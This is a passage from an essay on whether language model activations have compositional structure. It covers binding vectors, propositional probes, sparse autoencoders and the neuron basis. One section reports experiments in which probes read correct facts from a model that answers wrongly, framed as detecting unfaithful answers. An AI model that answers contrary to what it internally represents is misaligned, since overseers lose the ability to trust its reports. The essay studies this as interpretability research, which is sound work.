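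Requiring the map to generalise is a more principled restriction. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map scored low on sentences with names it had not seen in training. A map that had found how the network tracks the order of names should work for any names. Geiger and colleagues would say that a network implements a program even if only a contrived map connects the two, but they deny that this always explains much. A good explanation predicts what the network will do with new inputs. For instance, if a child solves the puzzle by comparing pairs, the child should also solve it when arrows replace the faces. The same standard suits the question of constituents, because they are supposed to explain how a system handles new combinations of familiar parts.

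### Representing structure and having structure

If a probe recovers a tree from new sentences, its controls are good, and interventions show that the network uses the information, then the network represents the tree. But the representation itself need not have parts arranged like those of the sentence. The phrase "a tree with three branches", for example, represents a tree without having the shape of one. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, separates the question of which states in a network represent something from the question of how those states are structured, and argues that a single network may use several formats.

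The structural probe does not show whether a network represents phrases as constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, that is, as units with their own content. Each word's activation might contain something like an address in the parse tree, and the number of links between any two words could be calculated from their addresses. Together the addresses would represent the whole tree, but no activation would have to stand for the phrase "the chef who ran to the store" as a unit.

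A network can meet all of Harding's conditions with representations that have no parts. Imagine one that handles a hundred sentences, in which any of ten animals chases any of ten animals, and gives each sentence a random vector, as in the example of Evans's hundred sentences. Its later layers recognise each vector and look up stored answers to questions such as who runs away. The vector for "cats chase dogs" carries information about both animals. We can tell that the network uses this information because, if we swap in the vector for "dogs chase cats", it answers that the cats run away. It can also misrepresent, since a typing error can lead it to produce the wrong vector and therefore give the wrong answer.

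So the network represents who chases whom, but its vector for "cats chase dogs" shares no more with its vector for "cats chase horses" than with any other sentence's vector. No separate component represents the cats, so we couldn't replace only that part of the meaning.

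## From concepts to propositions: how language models record what goes with what

A system that represents "kill humans" and one that represents "don't kill humans" both have the concepts *kill* and *humans* active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this example to argue that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to understand an AI system. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for propositions and the system's attitude to each one, such as believing it or having it as a goal. The attitude matters because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one.

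The long-term aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for keeping a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

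The log would consist of sentences, but Chalmers doesn't think a system needs a language of thought to have propositional attitudes. On most theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it, and neither condition requires a particular format. Chalmers counts a mouse's map-like representation of places, and even a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees, as propositional attitudes in a generalised sense. One could also keep an accurate log for the imaginary network at the end of the last section, which gives every sentence a random vector. So an accurate log would not show that activations have constituents. To find out whether they do, researchers have to examine how a model keeps track of which concepts go together.

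### Binding vectors

A model that reads "Greg is a nurse. Anna is a physicist." has to record more than four concepts, because the same four would be active if Anna were the nurse. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with matching tags, which it adds to their activations:

h(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁ and h(nurse) = g(nurse) + c₁

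h(Anna) = f(Anna) + b₂ and h(physicist) = g(physicist) + c₂

The vectors f(Greg) and g(nurse) represent the name and the occupation, and b₁ and c₁ are tags that mark them as the first pair. Feng and Steinhardt call these tags binding vectors. To answer a question about Greg's job, the model retrieves the occupation whose tag matches Greg's. If this is right, swapping the tags on "nurse" and "physicist" should make the model answer that Greg is a physicist.

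Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Each text said that two people lived in the capitals of two countries, without naming the cities (for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand). They then asked the model which city each person lived in. They couldn't observe a tag on its own, so they subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the difference over 500 samples. Because the countries varied from text to text, their contents cancelled out and left an estimate of c₂ − c₁. Adding this estimate to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that agreed with the original text.

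| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give the other person's city, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The edit left the contents usable, since the texts named only countries and the model still had to work out the capitals. If the code were holistic, there would be no reason to expect the edit to change the pairings while leaving the contents intact.

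The tags record more than a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. The tags also work outside the task they come from. In texts about three people, removing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). Adding tags estimated from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 31 per cent for random vectors.

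Models also use methods other than tags. In one task, the model Tulu classified film reviews using options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the end of each option with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. The words at these positions were the same and in the same order in both texts, so their contents and tags should have been the same too. Yet the edit almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter, which suggests that the activation for "Negative" contained the letter itself.

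### Assembling a proposition

Feng and colleagues used binding vectors to read whole propositions from a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu. Their method begins with linear probes for 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Each item's vector is its average activation minus the average for its category. A probe takes the dot product of an activation with every vector in a category and picks the item with the highest result, or none if all the results are below a threshold. In the text about Greg and Anna, the probes should find two names and two occupations.

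To find which directions in activation space hold the tags, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and moved the tags in each pair of activations to their midpoint, so the model could match people to countries only at chance. They then considered pushing the first name's activation in a direction x and the second's in the opposite direction, and likewise pushing the countries' activations along a direction y. Let F(x, y) be the average probability that the model gives to the correct country. Without a push, F is 0.5. It should rise if the model treats x and y as matching tags, and stay the same if either direction has nothing to do with binding. The matrix of second derivatives, ∂²F/∂x∂y, therefore shows which directions match. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions and called them the binding subspace.

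To score how well two activations belong together, they used a weighted dot product within this subspace:

d(s, t) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ

The columns of U are the 50 directions, and S holds their weights. For each country, food or occupation, the method picks the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Anna", the result is WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The method infers the relation WorksAs from the fact that "nurse" is an occupation, not from the activations. This is possible only because each category goes with exactly one relation.

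Feng and colleagues trained the method on simple template sentences. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. Each text contained six propositions about two people. The table gives scores, in per cent, for the probes and for asking the model directly. "All correct" means the list of propositions was exactly right. "Overlap" is the number of propositions on both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them, so a list with five right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 71 per cent.

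| Text | Probes: all correct | Probes: overlap | Asking: all correct | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 78 | 40 | 78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 98 | 99 | 7 | 49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

The probes transferred fairly well to stories and Spanish when measured by overlap, but they seldom got a whole Spanish story right. One reason was that the food probe identified the correct foods in only 58 per cent of the Spanish texts. Pairing also mattered, since the method never produced a fully correct list when Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with 50 random dimensions.

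They base their claim that a model can represent a text faithfully while answering unfaithfully on the last two rows. An instruction to give the opposite answer hardly affected the propositions the probes found. This is not very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to avoid it deliberately. A test of gender bias is more informative, since nobody told the model to answer wrongly. The texts stated the genders of two people whose occupations had strong gender stereotypes. The probes were less biased than the model's answers, but they also did worse when the text went against the stereotype. So the bias seems to affect how the model pairs the words as well as how it answers.

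Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied ordinary mistakes by giving models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe identified the correct action word about 32 per cent of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. In a similar task with six pairs, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Random pushes of the same size corrected fewer errors. Models therefore sometimes encode the right pairing without using it, though the probe could not find it in about two-thirds of the errors.

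### Longer lists

A tag might record that the text links two things, or only that both came first in their lists. Feng and colleagues found signs of both. Some of their texts introduced Alice and Bob as friends, then placed "the latter" in Germany and "the former" in France. The method got both countries right in 44 per cent of these texts. Random pairing would do so in 25 per cent, and pairing by order of mention would always be wrong.

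*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identified the tag as an "ordering ID". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reference that marks something as the first or second of its kind, regardless of the word used for it. Such a code works well for two or three pairs, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that it becomes unreliable in longer lists, where models combine it with two other methods.

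They separated the three methods by copying an activation from one text to another. For example, in the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They take the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the first text. If the activation records a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the first text. If it records the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it already points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

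In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where the model often chose an item close to the right position. A formula combining all three methods predicted a small Gemma model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every item was equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located order and word identity in separate subspaces of the queries and keys that attention compares.

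Even with several methods, models recall pairs less accurately as the number of pairs grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs it took for a model's recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This threshold ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most they could measure, across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Size alone did not explain the differences. Models in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a newer Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 24.

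Longer texts cause similar problems. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tested whether models could turn written descriptions into optimisation problems. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-Nano solved every short transportation problem but only 32 per cent of the long ones, which had the same structure but more data. In 86 per cent of its failures across the whole benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the right equations but put the wrong numbers in them.

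These limits alone are not evidence against constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn also set memory limits aside when they argued that human thought is productive. Confusing neighbours in a list is more revealing, because it suggests that tags are points on a continuous scale rather than sharply distinct symbols. Feng and Steinhardt had observed this directly when they built new tags by mixing existing ones. The model could distinguish two people if their tags were far enough apart, but could only guess when the tags were close.

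### Recording the relation

A tag that joins Greg to a city does not show whether he was born there or lives there. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with several relations for each person, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by Jose's birthplace and home. They numbered the people and relations in the order the text introduced them. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, "Berlin" is numbered (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation.

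In a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about eight billion parameters, a linear formula using only two to five directions could recover both numbers from the city's activation. Plotted along two of these directions, the activations formed a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui then gave the models a pattern to complete, such as "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?". Shifting the example city's activation from the first relation to the second made the model favour Jose's city under the second relation, so here the answer would move from Austin towards Berlin. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

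The relation axis encodes similarity in meaning as well as a count. Activations for relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", were closer together on the grid than activations for relations with different meanings, such as "hates being". All the texts were synthetic, however, and the directions found in one kind of text often worked in another only after correcting for the average difference between the two.

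### Whether a pointer is a part

Prakash and colleagues compare binding to a computer program's use of an address. The model stores one copy of the tag next to the information it will need later and another where the question arises. When the two copies match, attention fetches the information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that some of these pointers are useless without the text they point into. They copied an activation from a text in which the answer was "cod" into a text that never mentioned cod, and the model did not answer "cod". When they copied the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the model answered "cod".

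A binding vector therefore has no content of its own, since the same vector can mark a nurse, a country or a blue circle. In that sense it isn't a constituent, but it may still be part of a constituent structure. In "cats chase dogs", the order of the words affects the meaning without standing for anything, and binding vectors could do the same for activations. Similarly, a list stored on a computer still has items when they are scattered in memory and linked by addresses. On this reading, f(Greg) and g(nurse) are the constituents, and the binding vectors specify how they are arranged. This is bookkeeping, but any system that combines symbols needs some form of it.

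A tag also gets its significance entirely from its relations to other tags, which makes it a good example of a functional role. But these relations are local, since a tag's significance depends on which other activations in the same text have a matching tag. Tags therefore don't support the idea that content depends on the whole network.

The structure is spread over several activations, and adding them together would destroy it. The sum of the four activations for Greg, Anna and their jobs is

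f(Greg) + f(Anna) + g(nurse) + g(physicist) + b₁ + b₂ + c₁ + c₂,

and it stays the same if Greg and Anna exchange jobs. So tags of this kind work only while the words have separate vectors. They can't explain how one vector could carry a whole sentence, which would take something like the multiplication in a tensor product. What they do show about a single activation is more modest. The activation for "nurse" contains a content and a tag, and researchers can change the tag without changing the content.

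Matching tags also can't distinguish "Greg loves Anna" from "Anna loves Greg" if they record only that Greg, Anna and loving belong together. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by pairing things of different kinds, such as people and countries, where only the person can be the resident. The grid is an improvement because the same city can be a birthplace in one text and a home in another. But none of these experiments swaps the two participants in a relation, which is the case the argument from systematicity depends on.

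Chalmers finds the propositional probes suggestive but far from the open-ended method that thought logging would need. They cover three relations and a fixed vocabulary, and they can detect only what the text presents as true, not goals or degrees of confidence. Their scores were also too noisy to clearly distinguish the second person from the third in a text about three people.

Negation is a more basic problem. The method assigns every occupation it finds to a name and has no step for rejecting a pair. Given "Greg is not a nurse", it would list WorksAs(Greg, nurse) if the probes detected both words. It would do the same with "Anna thinks that Greg is a nurse", and it could do nothing with "every nurse knows a physicist", which contains no names. To tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", a probe would have to detect the negation and determine what it applies to.

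## Breaking activations into features, and what the features leave out

Propositional probes can find only the names, foods and occupations that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need such a list, is a small network that learns to express a language model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which texts activate each vector and try to work out what it represents. If activations have constituents, these vectors might correspond to them.

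From an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W f + b

The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, often 16,000 or more for an activation with a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so most features are inactive at any one time. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The second line multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength in f and adds up the results. Training adjusts Wₑ, W, b and c to minimise

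‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the features' strengths. Designers fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, such as the top 64.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the network uses them to represent three concepts: cat (1, 0), roof (−0.6, 0.8) and salt (−0.6, −0.8). Let these vectors be the columns of W and the rows of Wₑ, and set b and c to zero. A text about a cat gives the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.6 and −0.6. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the list is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more concepts than it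 has dimensions. Superposition causes errors when concepts occur together. A text about a cat on a roof gives (0.4, 0.8), whose dot products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.88, so the autoencoder picks the right two features but gives each less than half its true strength.

Anthropic (2025) describes features as interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations. Training an autoencoder rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the features are interpretable or that the model uses them. Researchers check whether a feature is interpretable by reading the texts that activate it most, or having a language model read them. They check whether the model uses it by adding its direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes.

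*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) recounts how the method grew. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic published 4,096 features from a single-layer transformer. In 2024, they trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they set it high, the model talked only about the bridge and claimed to be it. Such experiments show that features can influence what a model writes, although the features often have to be set to strengths they never reach on ordinary text.

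### Features and arrangement

If an autoencoder has one feature each for cats, dogs and chasing, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" activate the same three features. The list of active features is a bag of concepts, which Chalmers found insufficient for telling "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". The list can record how concepts are arranged only if individual features do, for example if one stands for cats chasing and another for cats being chased.

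An autoencoder might well find separate features for cats as subject and cats as object even in a network that has constituents. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that binds concepts to roles by multiplying concept vectors by matrices, so that its activation is A(cats) + B(dogs) when cats chase dogs. If there are m concepts, the autoencoder will find about 2m directions, because every concept appears once multiplied by A and once multiplied by B. They call these duplicates echo features. The dictionary would list the two cat features as separate entries, without showing that they are related. A researcher reading it would conclude that the network uses a pair code, with unrelated vectors for cats as subject and cats as object, when it has one vector for cats and two matrices that can give any concept its role.

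A list of features leaves out how its entries are related. If A is invertible, the matrix BA⁻¹ turns every chaser feature into the matching chased feature. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many seemingly redundant features. Finding one would be strong evidence for constituents, because it would provide the link between John-as-agent and John-as-patient that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing.

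Tensor products create even more entries. If a network multiplies two concept vectors and compresses the result to the length of an activation, each pair of concepts gets its own direction. With 10,000 concepts, there are 100 million possible directions, and each one would look like a basic feature. Anthropic's 2023 dictionary has some entries that fit this description. It has one feature for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Many other combinations would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture" and call such undiscovered features dark matter.

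The tags from the last section that bind Greg to his job may also be dark matter. A tag only has to match its partner and differ from the other tags in the same text, so it could point in a nearly random direction each time. A dictionary of recurring directions would then have no entry for the tags, which record what goes with what. Wattenberg and Viégas describe all these arguments as conjectural, and they worked them out for idealised networks.

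### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder can also learn combined features that the network does not use. In an example that Grindrod takes from Patrick Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has the five features circle, square, red, blue and green, while a larger one has six, one for each coloured shape. This can happen because the training objective penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding a vector of length one for blue and a perpendicular vector of length one for square. With separate features, each has strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum has strength √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the six combined features give a lower training loss once the dictionary has room for them, even though the network represents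 colour and shape with separate vectors.

A dictionary full of very specific features is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks constituents. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that some features in larger dictionaries break down into features from smaller dictionaries, and that smaller dictionaries miss some features altogether. They concluded that no single dictionary is the right one. Grindrod treats this conclusion as preliminary because it rests on two autoencoders, but the arithmetic above gives a general reason to expect something like it.

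In a related effect, called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If a dictionary has a feature for the name Lily, it can reduce the sparsity penalty by switching off its feature for women's names whenever the name is Lily. The general feature then stands for women's names other than Lily. It therefore fails a requirement for constituents, which have to make the same contribution wherever they occur.

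Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 that are active on the same token more often than chance would predict. One cluster in Gemma 2 responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One of its features is active in every case, and others respond to "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features combine to express quantities that have no feature of their own. The "some of" feature is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost all of".

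Another cluster, in GPT-2, has one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second Tuesday feature when examined alone. Combined with any of the day features, the eighth feature marks tokens with no space in front, such as "Friday" at the start of a line. It contributes the same thing for all seven days, as one would expect of a constituent, but a researcher who read the features one by one would miss this.

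Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 49,152 features. In larger dictionaries, features were active together less often and formed smaller clusters. The researchers suggest that finer features can act more independently. But the same change would occur if larger dictionaries were replacing combinations with single features, as with the blue square, so the result does not show that the network's own concepts are independent.

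### New combinations of familiar concepts

A network whose activations encode constituents should be able to handle combinations that were absent from its training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes and sparse autoencoders can read such combinations from activations. They generated artificial activations as y = Wz, where z lists the strengths of the concepts present and W maps them into fewer dimensions. They kept certain pairs of concepts from occurring together in training, then tested on only those pairs.

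The three concepts from the toy example show how a probe can fail. Suppose the training texts mention a cat on a roof, (0.4, 0.8), and salt on a roof, (−1.2, 0), but never a cat with salt, which would be (0.4, −0.8). A probe that reports a cat whenever the second number is above 0.4 classifies both training combinations correctly but misses the cat in the new one. A probe that uses the first number can get all three right, but nothing in the training texts favors it.

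A sparse autoencoder can fail for two reasons. One is poor inference, where its dictionary is right but its single quick calculation assigns the wrong strengths, as it did for the cat on the roof. A slower method searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. Infinitely many sets of strengths reproduce (0.4, 0.8) exactly, namely cat 1 + 1.2t, roof 1 + t and salt t for any t ≥ 0. Their total is smallest at t = 0, so a search that minimises the same penalty finds a cat and a roof at full strength.

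The other possible cause is a poor dictionary. Since cats never appear without roofs in the training texts, the autoencoder might learn one direction for a cat on a roof, about (0.45, 0.89), and none for cats. No combination of this direction with the roof and salt directions, using strengths of zero or more, equals (0.4, −0.8), so searching longer doesn't help.

To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the slow search the true dictionary. A simple classifier trained on the resulting lists identified the target concept in about 97 per cent of the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. With the dictionary a sparse autoencoder had learned, the search did not do meaningfully better than the autoencoder itself. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionary, whose directions were often far from the true ones.

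An older method, which alternates between searching for feature strengths and improving the dictionary, did better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92 per cent on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, its dictionaries were poor too. More training data helped this method but not the autoencoders.

No one has repeated the test of new combinations on a language model, because nobody knows a language model's true concepts and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary text classification, using activations from Gemma 2. The older method averaged 95.8 per cent, the linear probe 95.6 and the autoencoder 94.6. This ranking matches the one in the artificial experiments, but the differences are small and these tests contain no new combinations.

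The experiments suggest that when a probe or an autoencoder cannot find the cat in a new combination, the network may still have represented it as a separate part. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a million concepts, a hundred of them active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a search needs activations of roughly 920 numbers to recover the active concepts, while a linear formula needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations of around 4,096 numbers, which would be enough for the search but not for the linear formula. However, the next layer of a network cannot run a long search, so a concept that only a search can recover may be in the activation without being available to the rest of the model.

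### Yellow shovels

If features are parts of a meaning, adding an adjective to a noun should add features and leave the noun's features alone. A yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, each with up to five adjectives in front. They put the phrases into sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel" and recorded which features were active at the noun. Their measure was

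lost share = (features active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (features active for "shovel").

If "shovel" activates 50 features and only 40 of them remain active when the word follows "yellow", the lost share is 20 per cent. In language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the lost share was typically 20 to 60 per cent, and it rose with each added adjective. Bolik and colleagues also ran the test on artificial activations they had built by adding concepts together. Sufficiently large autoencoders largely passed, so the method can detect simple addition when it is present.

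Bolik and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of a small Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had already used them. At the noun, about 80 per cent of these had faded to near zero before the ReLU, and few had turned strongly negative, so the adjective mostly removed a component rather than adding an opposing one. Absorption, in which a feature for yellow tools replaces the one for tools, could also cause losses, but dictionaries designed to reduce it lost features at similar rates.

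These results count against treating the set of active features as a list of the concepts in a phrase. It is less clear what they show about the activations themselves. A set ignores strength, so a feature that drops from just above zero to just below counts as lost. Some features may also record facts that adding the adjective changes, such as whether the previous word is "a". A more direct test would leave out the autoencoder and check whether the change in activations from "shovel" to "yellow shovel" equals the change from "bucket" to "yellow bucket".

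In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues compared the overlap between sets of features with people's judgments of how typical something is of its category. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so if the features matched human concepts, "robin" should share more features with "bird" than "penguin" does. In most categories, however, feature overlap was almost unrelated to people's typicality rankings. It was more closely related to the similarity between the model's activations. A set of features therefore need not match a human concept, even if each feature has a readable label.

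### Products of features

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the autoencoder so that features can combine in other ways than by addition. Their decoder adds a vector for each pair of active features, weighted by the product of their strengths, and another for each triple:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖcᵢⱼₖ

A set of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn each pair's vector separately. PolySAE therefore computes all the pair and triple vectors from a small shared set of directions, which adds at most 3 per cent to the size of the autoencoder for GPT-2. For the name "Starbucks", an ordinary autoencoder either has a separate feature for the company or activates "star" and "coffee" just as it would for a text about drinking coffee under the stars. PolySAE can add a further vector for the pair "star" and "coffee".

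Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the single most informative feature classified texts. On GPT-2, the average score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 out of 100 in one comparison. On Gemma 2, the gain in the corresponding comparison was less than one point. The reconstruction error stayed about the same and was sometimes slightly higher. This is a weakness in the evidence, because we would expect the new terms to reduce the error if activations contained products that sums can't capture.

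They also argue that the products reflect composition rather than which features tend to occur together. The strength of a pair's vector correlated only 0.06 with how often the pair occurred, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary covariance of features. But random pair vectors would also have a correlation near zero, so this figure rules out co-occurrence without supporting composition. Better evidence comes from a language model's ratings of how well each pair matched the combined concept its two features suggest. Of 70,000 pairs, 12 per cent scored above 0.9 out of 1.

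Another test of PolySAE pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of two features and checked whether the model became more likely to write the combined concept. Pushing along "Canada" and "oil", for instance, led it to complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". The pushes raised the rank of the intended word in 230 of 324 cases and lowered it in three. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts. However, each push used the sum of the two features' own directions and left out the pair vector, so the test shows that training with products gives better single features but doesn't test the products themselves.

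"Starbucks" is also an odd example of composition. Someone who knows what stars and coffee are can't infer that Starbucks is a company, just as a learner who knows "kicked" and "bucket" can't infer that someone has died, so a pair vector for "Starbucks" stores an exception. "Genetically modified", which Koromilas and colleagues also found, is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by composition, because its meaning comes from its parts.

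Products of this kind also don't solve the problem of arrangement. The product of the strengths of "cats" and "dogs" is the same in either order, and so is the vector that goes with it, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would still get the same reconstruction unless the features themselves differed. A tensor product avoids this because it multiplies each animal by a slot rather than by the other animal.

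### Single neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on the neuron, a unit that networks already have. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Earlier researchers had found that a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These researchers took such responses as a sign of superposition and turned to autoencoders to separate the superposed features.

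In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence. In the image model that most influenced them, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. At least 99 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the model's design that left its size and training data unchanged. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general, and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function if we count their positive and negative activity separately.

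In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one Qwen language model for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features.

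Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Because these topics have nothing else in common, the neuron might seem to mix unrelated concepts if described by what activates it, but it adds the same name each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

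A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers disagree about how far these findings extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. So larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons but are harder to read in full. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that the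 choice of prompts matters, since one purpose of interpretability is to catch behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to test.

Neurons have a clear advantage as candidate constituents because the network's design fixes how many there are and which vector each one adds. The list doesn't depend on a penalty or dictionary size chosen by a researcher. The "John" neuron also behaves as a constituent should, making the same contribution in unrelated contexts. But that contribution encodes only the name, not which John the text is about or what John did. A sum of such vectors is an unstructured bag, just as a sum of autoencoder features is. Facts also seem to be spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts.

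### Features and holism

Grindrod argues that the discovery of millions of readable features does not refute the view that meaning in language models is holistic, although the two seem to conflict. The case for holism starts from Word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words from their neighbours. Words used in similar ways get nearby vectors. The space represents "king" as close to "queen" and "prince" and far from "breakfast", and nothing in it links the word to any actual king. Transformers refine these vectors to fit the context, but they still arrange them by similarity.

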